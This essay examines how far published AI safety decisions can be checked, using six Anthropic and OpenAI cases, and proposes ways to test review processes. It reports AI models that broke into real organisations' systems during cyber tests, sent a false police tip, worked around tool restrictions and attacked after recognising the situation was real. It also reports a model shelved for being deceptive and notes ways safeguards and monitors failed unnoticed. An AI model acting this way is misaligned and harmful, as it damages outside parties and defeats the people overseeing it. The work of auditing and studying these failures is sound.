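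Cotra traces the problem to the science, which has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every claim a company makes and still miss the main danger. Cotra therefore thinks that the most urgent task is to produce much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should form and test hypotheses as scientists do, as well as checking companies' claims.

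They should also publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but no longer their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra expects several benefits. Developers could copy and test each other's precautions, which they now struggle to do because system cards and risk reports leave out too much detail. Independent scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that gave them access.

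Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows how hard it is to repeat this. An investigation of a single incident can reveal a great deal without explaining how a company trains its models, but an assessment of how fast a company's research is accelerating depends on facts that would help its rivals. Cotra wants developers to learn from each other's safety work, but the same disclosure may teach them how to build more capable models.

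When the evidence has to stay secret, a company could show all of it to a second evaluator, who would publish a conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. Agreement between the two would be only weakly reassuring, as it is when ethics committees agree after reading the same application. But if they disagreed, readers would learn that the conclusion depended on which evaluator the company had chosen.

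## Cases where published safety decisions can be compared with later facts

Outsiders can also check a published safety decision against later facts, since information the company lacked or left out often comes to light. Six decisions and disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI allow this comparison. In each case, it matters who found the later facts and whether a careful reader could have inferred them from the original documents.

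### A survey of 16 employees

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule out the danger, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this threshold.

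According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it near zero. Even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low, and METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

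Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the actual question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no" in its summary. The company did not put similar questions to the employees whose first answers implied low risk, so its follow-ups could only make the result more reassuring.

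Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". People tend to shift their stated views towards an audience's when they know what the audience thinks, as Tetlock found in his experiments. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with them.

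METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Another objection was that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction, and Anthropic's case did not cover that possibility.

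METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it made its original decision, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the February report alone. The rating was apparently right, but a reviewer who checked only that would have missed how little the survey supported it.

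A careful reader could have discovered part of this. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently, and anyone could see that 16 is a small number. But METR got the full list of questions, and learned about the missing answer, through private correspondence with the company. After pointing out the miscount, METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Similarly, in March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and expected the public text to change to match a revised draft. In both cases, outside review seems to have improved what the public could read, but only after the model was in use.

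### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The possibility that METR had found missing in February was the main issue by the time of Anthropic's next risk report, which was published on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the changes since February, an update to the safety policy's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company seemed less confident in that rating than before, because its best tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

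Anthropic had been less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

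The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. If a company's central estimate is just below a threshold, the chance that the true value is above it is not far below half, and somewhat less if the company suspects its estimate is too high. A reader who saw "not yet" would probably have assumed a much smaller chance. Secrecy is a weak excuse for this wording, since competitors would have learned hardly anything more about how Anthropic trains its models from "about two".

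METR published two documents on the subject on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. The other document was its independent assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

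| Account | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, plausibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's indicators | 1.97 |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2, or between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks |
| The same assessment with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

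Anthropic's public statement was about how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas METR's assessment measured how fast the models were improving, whatever the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is still "not yet" two. METR's assessment therefore does not prove Anthropic's statement false, but it does show that the statement gave readers a poor idea of how close and uncertain the judgement was.

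Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks outsiders had good reason to expect something like this speed-up, and notes that Anthropic's system cards had given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. But he also points out that, from released models alone, someone could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became hard to deny only when METR added data from models that Anthropic had not released. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. If these specialists underestimated the speed-up, ordinary readers of the August report had little chance of working it out for themselves.

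Even after November, readers could check only part of the argument. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which may be the most important claim in its assessment. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. More broadly, METR had to withhold most of the evidence it had found most informative. Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one, but readers can't confirm that it is.

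Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows for either basis, so the announcement did not concede that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. But if the policy already allowed for expected progress as a basis in August, Anthropic had a good reason to announce then that it had met the threshold, because its estimate was just below two and probably rising.

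Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of an investigation for which Anthropic had given it the private version and much other data. The public learned about the difference in wording because Anthropic let METR compare the private and public versions and publish the result.

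### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, and its February 2026 risk report rated the danger from chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, the company revealed that until April 2026 the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

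Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms during the gap and generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the weaker attackers it plans for. It thought someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

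The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations, so no reviewer received an alert. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

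This is partly reassuring, because if thousands of contractors had openly asked for help with weapons, the scan would probably have found many more than 62 transcripts. But someone who knew that the company might check could have split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic should know how many red-teaming conversations its testers had tried to make harmful, and comparing that total with the number of them the scan flagged could help to estimate how much it missed.

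Anthropic found the gap itself and revised the February rating to a less favourable one, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low". Nobody outside the company could have discovered the problem by reading the February report. METR's evaluators, who had studied that report most closely, were no better placed to find it, because they had reviewed only the section on automated research. They mentioned in a footnote that they had not examined the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. An outside review of one section can easily give readers the impression that the whole document was checked.

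The gap also shows a weakness in the otherwise sensible practice of auditing safeguards by sampling logged sessions and checking whether the monitor was running. The faulty setting stopped the system from recording flagged traffic, so an auditor who sampled only the monitor's records could have found nothing wrong. To catch this fault, the auditor would have had to list every way people could reach the model and send a forbidden request through each one.

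Publishing this was bad for the company because it produced headlines about bioweapons. The gap had closed in April, and no outsider seems to have known about it. A developer that published only a short assurance about its filters could have had the same gap without anyone learning of it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's August report also covered monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, and sandboxing, which means isolating a model from outside systems while it trains or takes tests. The company already knew that this isolation could fail. On 30 July it had disclosed that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises meant to be simulations.

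TechSpot reported the July findings as three incidents spanning six runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic had reviewed. Those 141,006 were the cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. We don't know from this total how often Claude came across a real system that it might have attacked, so we can't use the resulting rate, about one in 23,500 runs, to estimate how often it attacks such a system when it finds one.

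The set was also incomplete because Anthropic's first search had missed a group of evaluations with internet access. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is an even less useful rate, since most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

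The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The behaviour was common under those conditions, which nobody could have guessed from six runs in 141,006. This does not mean that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of ordinary uses.

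The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its report on the model's sabotage risk on 11 February, and METR reviewed an unredacted copy. Neither the report nor the review could account for the incident, because Anthropic did not find it until August. METR could examine the company's argument and its redactions, but nobody had yet searched the collection that contained the relevant transcript.

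On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a wider range of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. That is consistent with its September statement that it had found no other cases as severe, but a reader in September could easily have taken that statement to mean there was little else to find.

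Fortune and the Business Times reported in October that Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went into spam and apparently did no damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its account, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check that the impact was minimal.

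Anthropic took a similar view of the four hacking incidents. It stressed that Claude had kept trying to solve the exercises it was given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what it did. But Anthropic also reported that when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. The company released that transcript for others to study, which gave outsiders a way to dispute Anthropic's interpretation.

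METR did review the August report's section on misaligned behaviour, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find bad inferences in it but not incidents the company missed. Anthropic redacted nothing from this review. Its heavy redactions came in November, after METR had seen far more, so a lack of redactions may only mean that the reviewers saw little worth hiding.

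### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The harm occurred during testing of a model, but OpenAI's published framework required safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability. OpenAI acknowledged only after the break-in that Astra might have that capability. A reader of the framework could therefore have noticed that its strictest checks came late, but could not have predicted that an evaluation would reach another company's systems.

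METR's investigators added to OpenAI's first account of what had happened, although they too had limited access. Cotra's account suggests that readers can judge the evidence in METR's report much better than the evidence behind the redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The victim of this incident also had its own computers and its own interest in finding out what had gone wrong. A company that harms an outsider can't fully control what the public learns, because the outsider may publish its own evidence. But no one outside Anthropic had any reason to notice that a filter was off on a contractor platform. Incidents with victims are therefore probably easier to discover than failures that haven't hurt anyone yet, even though the latter would take less work to fix.

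OpenAI built a test from this episode afterward, so no earlier safety document could have included that test's results. A review panel could have followed every rule and recorded every objection and still not learned how readily GPT-5.6 Sol would attack in this situation, unless someone had thought to test it.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The company's own staff found the problem before the public could use the model.

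The decision fits OpenAI's earlier reliance on Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, because a successor that deceived people more often would have weakened that safeguard. A reader of Astra's system card could have predicted that such a successor ought to fail, but could not have known that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people more often.

Holding back a finished model costs money and gives competitors time, so it is better evidence of a working review than any description of the review. But it is only one decision, and outsiders don't know how far the model fell short, whether anyone in the company argued for releasing it, or whether a slightly better model would have passed. OpenAI may also have been especially cautious because the Hugging Face break-in was recent.

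Because the release was blocked, nobody will learn whether the model would have harmed the public. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI published both models' results on the alignment tests that stopped the earlier release, readers could see whether the newer model was clearly better or whether the company had become more willing to accept the problem.

### What the six cases can support

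No one working only from published documents discovered the most important later fact in any of these cases. Anthropic's staff found the filter gap and most of the incidents on real systems by going back through transcripts. Private material helped METR find the weaknesses in the survey and the difference between the two versions of the August report. The UK AI Security Institute learned how Mythos 5 would behave by testing it. Published documents helped outsiders understand these discoveries and hold the companies to their earlier statements.

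Openness contributed to at least one discovery. Anthropic found the January incident because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing the material for an outsider revealed that the first search had been incomplete, without anyone at METR having to spot the problem. This is good evidence that openness can supplement verification, but in this case the openness was to an investigator with access to the transcripts. A published description of Anthropic's review process would not have had the same effect.

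In the four Anthropic cases, the first account was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Companies have an obvious motive to reassure, but the pattern could also come from how such cases become public. Evaluators and journalists mostly look for dangers that a company has understated. A company that overstated a danger has little reason to publish a correction, and if it needlessly blocks a release, nobody sees the model behave well. Companies may therefore have overstated dangers in other cases without anyone checking.

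The cases are too few and too unusual to show how often safety decisions are wrong. Four of the six come from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and let METR compare a public version with a private one. This does not show that Anthropic makes more mistakes than other developers. Suppose one company publishes 100 detailed claims, of which 10 are wrong, and outsiders catch five of the errors. Another publishes 10 vague claims, of which five are wrong, and outsiders catch one. The first company has more known errors, although the second is wrong five times as often.

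Ranking developers by how few public corrections they make would therefore reward those that disclose least. Counting redactions against developers would have the same effect, because a developer that never commissions an assessment like METR's has nothing to redact. Anthropic had to show METR the key evidence before METR could report that Anthropic had removed most of it.

The later facts also do not prove that the models should have stayed unreleased. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings in both of its reviews on automated research, and Anthropic's revised ratings for biological weapons and misaligned behaviour were still low. The change was in how well the evidence supported those ratings. In the five cases other than GPT-6.1 Astra, that correction came after people were already using the models or the models had already acted on real systems.

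## How to test whether a review process produces safety or only trust

A document is evidence of safety only if it would probably have looked different if the decision behind it had been unsound. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have read the same whether or not the company's filters were running on its contractor platforms, so it was not evidence that they were.

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a full record should raise their confidence in a release decision. Suppose the reader starts out 90% confident that the decision is sound, meaning that the dangers and safeguards are roughly as the company believes. Suppose also that companies publish a full record after 95% of sound decisions and 90% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 900 are sound, and 855 of those have a full record, as do 90 of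 the 100 unsound ones. Seeing a full record should therefore raise the reader's confidence only from 90% to 855/945, or about 90.5%.

Now suppose an outside laboratory re-tests the safeguards, and 95% of sound decisions pass but only 20% of unsound ones do. A pass raises the reader's confidence to 855/875, or about 97.7%.

| Evidence | Share of sound decisions with it | Share of unsound decisions with it | Confidence with it | Confidence without it |
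|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full published record | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| Pass in an outside re-test | 95% | 20% | 97.7% | 36.0% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation depends on how much more often sound decisions produce the evidence than unsound ones do, not on how long or detailed the record is.

A re-test can also be weak evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. If a rushed re-test passed 80% of unsound decisions, a pass would raise confidence only to 91.4%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an even weaker option, in which evaluators announce that a review took place but publish no findings, so a review that went badly could lead to the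 same announcement as one that went well.

### Planting flaws

A tester can measure how well a company's reviewers catch mistakes by planting flaws, such as a miscounted failure rate, in realistic safety files. GAO's undercover test of three ethics committees worked this way but was too small to give a rate. If the reviewers catch all 20 planted flaws, the tester can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of such flaws, because reviewers with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 20. If they miss two, that lower limit falls to 72%. The tester also has to include files without flaws, to see whether the reviewers object to everything.

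Experienced reviewers can miss many errors. The medical journal *BMJ* put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to its reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal invited 607 reviewers, and those who took part found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

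AI reviewers do better but still miss some kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and 11 systems and settings together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The equivalent in AI safety would be a system card that leaves out a failed test. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models quickly reached the maximum score, which shows how a company could get a flattering score by planting obvious flaws.

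Openness can mislead a reviewer. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed AI models pairs of nearly identical machine-learning experiments, one of which had a planted flaw. The strongest models chose the sounder design, whichever came first, about 78% of the time. Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it gave more detail, even when that detail was the flaw. One model excused a leak of information into the experiment because it was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure".

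Models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one of the designs contained a flaw, so a panel that knows a test is under way will probably look better than it is. Someone outside the company should choose the flaws and the timing. Most of the work is in writing flaws that are subtle but real. After human experts checked a sample of the *Tampered ML* flaws, the researchers estimated that 86% of the full set were valid. Without such a check, a tester could blame reviewers for missing a flaw that wasn't there.

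### Two panels, one file

Another test is to give the same file to two panels that don't know each other's verdicts. This measures how much the decision depends on who reviews it. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites many studies that found little agreement between reviewers of scientific grants, conference papers and journal articles.

The overlap between the panels can also help estimate how many problems both missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the first panel finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second panel found half of the first panel's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, and the total is about 20. The panels found 16 different problems between them, so both missed about four.

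The estimate assumes that the panels miss problems independently. If some problems are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher than the estimate. This method would not have detected any of the seven omissions in Litvak's experiment. A second panel also roughly doubles the cost of review, and a company could waste the money by choosing like-minded people or letting the panels talk to each other.

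### What review changed and what it stopped

The company could log each problem that reviewers raise, what it did in response, and how the model or safeguard performed before and after. This log would show whether review has any effect on the product. Keeping it would take little work, apart from repeating the tests.

Outsiders can rarely trace what a review changed. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard University's Belfer Center, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in identifiable models or developers. For 154 of these (86%), the company had not publicly described a specific, proportionate response that it credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, and a public log would show which ones.

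Reviewers can pad a log with trivial changes, much as ethics committees edit the wording of consent forms. A change should therefore count only if the result it was meant to improve is better when measured again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document their corrections and an outside verifier then re-test the system, also checking whether the corrections broke anything.

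The rate of refusals and delays is even easier to collect, but a higher rate does not mean that a panel stops more dangerous models. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A panel that blocks 30 models at random will stop three of the dangerous ones on average and release seven. A careful panel might block only 10 models, eight of them dangerous, and release the other two dangerous ones.

A low refusal rate is ambiguous too, because developers may fix problems before they submit a model. The numbers are also small, so a panel that has approved all ten models it reviewed might still refuse up to a quarter of models in the long run. A company could raise its rate by submitting a model it never meant to release, or by blaming a commercial delay on safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than a refusal rate because there are reports of what the tests found.

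### Forecasts that someone can score

Before a release, reviewers can write down the probability of events that will soon either happen or not. The Brier score is a common way to evaluate such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the results, where a result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

| Event within 90 days of release | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
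|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers defeat the main cyber safeguard | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The company corrects a result in the system card | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| A monitor stops working for over an hour | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The model exceeds its authorised task in a confirmed incident | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

This imaginary panel scores 1.10/4, or 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by answering 50% every time. Most of its error comes from its confidence in the cyber safeguard.

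Reviewers get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a reviewer thinks an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Changing a forecast to please an executive therefore makes the reviewer's expected score worse.

Forecasting might take each reviewer an hour or two per release, though distinguishing skill from luck would take dozens of forecasts. A panel could get an excellent score by forecasting only things that almost never happen. To prevent this, an outsider should choose the questions and compare the panel with someone who always forecasts the average rate. Someone other than the reviewers should also decide what happened, since a company that stopped looking for incidents would seem to have few. The method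 can't test forecasts of catastrophe, because if none occurs, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same score.

### Checking that safeguards are on

A tester can send forbidden requests to a model by every route people use to reach it and count how many get through. This test would have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Testing once before release isn't enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but someone loosens a filter, connects a new tool or changes which requests go to which model. An audit of the old setup is then weak evidence about the new one. Software can repeat the test every day at low cost.

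The testers should use ordinary accounts, because the company or the model could treat known test accounts differently. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

This test shows whether a safeguard is on, but even a weak safeguard can be on all the time. To learn how strong a safeguard is, the company needs skilled people to attack it.

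### Searching for what review missed

After a release, someone can search old transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed. This should be someone other than the original reviewers, who have a reason to find nothing and will tend to look where they looked before. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests missed one of the four incidents.

Planted incidents can show how thorough the search is. If the searchers find 40 of 50 planted incidents, they are catching about 80%, so finding eight real incidents suggests there are about ten in total. This estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to recognise than planted ones. The search may be expensive, since it can involve reading millions of private conversations, probably with AI's help. A company can make the result look better by defining incidents narrowly or by choosing which logs to hand over. Brundage and colleagues recommend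 that auditors sample logs at random and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

Experts Krywko interviewed disagree about how useful such sampling is. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe models without the models detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, since a search of old transcripts can show that a past review was poor but comes too late to replace testing before release.

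### Where outside audits fit

Outside auditors could run most of these tests and would be more believable than the company. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators also got money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can establish.

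| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
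| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them about its practices. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

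The levels are useful because they stop a company from presenting a three-week test as a full investigation. But a level describes how hard the auditors looked, which is a fact about process. Nobody knows what share of unsound decisions would pass an audit at each level, and the Bayes calculation depends on that number. Planting flaws for auditors to find could help to estimate it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't disclose when asked. They compared auditing tools on these models and found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model. An auditor who finds one kind of planted behaviour may therefore miss another.

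Auditing also combines different kinds of work. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticises papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* for not distinguishing between producing facts and analysing evidence, which may need very different skills. Attacking a safeguard produces a fact, while a second panel analyses facts that the company supplies. A company that hires only analysts will get an independent opinion based on data it supplied itself.

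Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, want developers to publish a measure called Verification Coverage alongside a model's capability scores. It applies to a particular use of a model, such as medical diagnosis, and has six yes-or-no components:

- the use falls within an authorised area
- someone can check the outputs
- someone monitors for failures after release
- a named party is responsible
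- the people affected can get reasons and appeal
- there are set conditions for withdrawing the system.

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a system that meets five components and fails one scores zero. An average would give it 83% and hide the failure. This rule suits safety because a clear appeals process doesn't make up for a missing monitor. It would be hard to meet in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices (9.0%) had a prospective study to monitor them after release.

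Some components are better evidence than others. A company could satisfy the monitoring component by documenting a valid plan, whether or not the monitor would catch anything. Ontario's hospitals similarly reported nearly perfect compliance with their surgical checklist. Monitoring should count as present only if it has caught planted failures. More fundamentally, nobody can reliably check whether a frontier model would undermine human control. Konrad and colleagues accept that their rule withholds authorisation where no check exists, though an accountable human could still use the system as an aid. If applied strictly to loss of control, the rule might block every frontier model from acting autonomously where the consequences are serious.

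### Does trust follow results or presentation?

While all of these tests examine the review, a reverse test measures whether the public's trust changes when the results change or only when the presentation does.

Researchers could show people summaries of an imaginary release and randomly vary how many attacks the safeguards stop and whether the summary describes the review at length. Suppose people rated their trust out of 100 as follows.

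| | Safeguards stop 99% of attacks | Safeguards stop 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Brief notice | 52 | 50 |
| Full account of the review | 66 | 64 |

In this made-up example, trust in the company falls by two points when 20 times as many attacks get through, and rises by 14 points when the description is fuller. Public approval would then be almost worthless as evidence of safety. If the figures were reversed, approval would be stronger evidence.

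Members of the public might ignore the results because they don't know whether 80% is bad, so researchers should also test regulators, insurers and others who act on these documents. The differences in results should be ones that specialists consider serious. The survey is cheap, but it can't show whether the review works, since the public may respond only to presentation even when the panel is careful. A company could also misuse the survey to find the most persuasive presentation.

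### One imaginary release file

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and its file contains the results of every test.

| Test | What the file reports | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Published record | 40 pages of minutes and a 9–0 vote | Very little |
| Planted flaws | Reviewers caught 17 of 20 and objected to 2 of 20 sound files | They probably catch at least 66% of such flaws |
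| Two panels | One found 9 problems and the other 8, with 6 in common | About 12 problems exist and the panels found 11, not counting any the file conceals |
| Log of changes | 31 changes, 26 of them to wording; one cut successful attacks from 12% to 4% | Review strengthened at least one safeguard |
| Refusals | 1 of the last 8 models | Hardly anything |
| Forecasts | Brier score of 0.13 on 40 events, of which 20% happened | The panel has some skill, since always forecasting 20% would score 0.16 |
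| Safeguard checks | Filters worked on 10 of 11 routes | People can reach the model without a filter |
| Incident search | Outsiders found 45 of 50 planted incidents and 9 real ones, 6 of which the company knew about | About 10 real incidents exist, and the company had noticed about 60% of them |
| Outside audit | Level 1, with no serious faults found | The auditors couldn't confirm what happens in practice |
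| Trust survey | Results moved trust by 2 points and presentation by 14 | Public approval is not evidence of safety |

A reader with only the published record would see a unanimous panel, but anyone who reads the whole file should want the company to delay the release. The company needs to fix the eleventh route and test it again, and good results elsewhere in the table don't make up for that gap. Someone should also read the three newly discovered incidents before the release, because one severe incident could undermine the company's argument that the model is safe.

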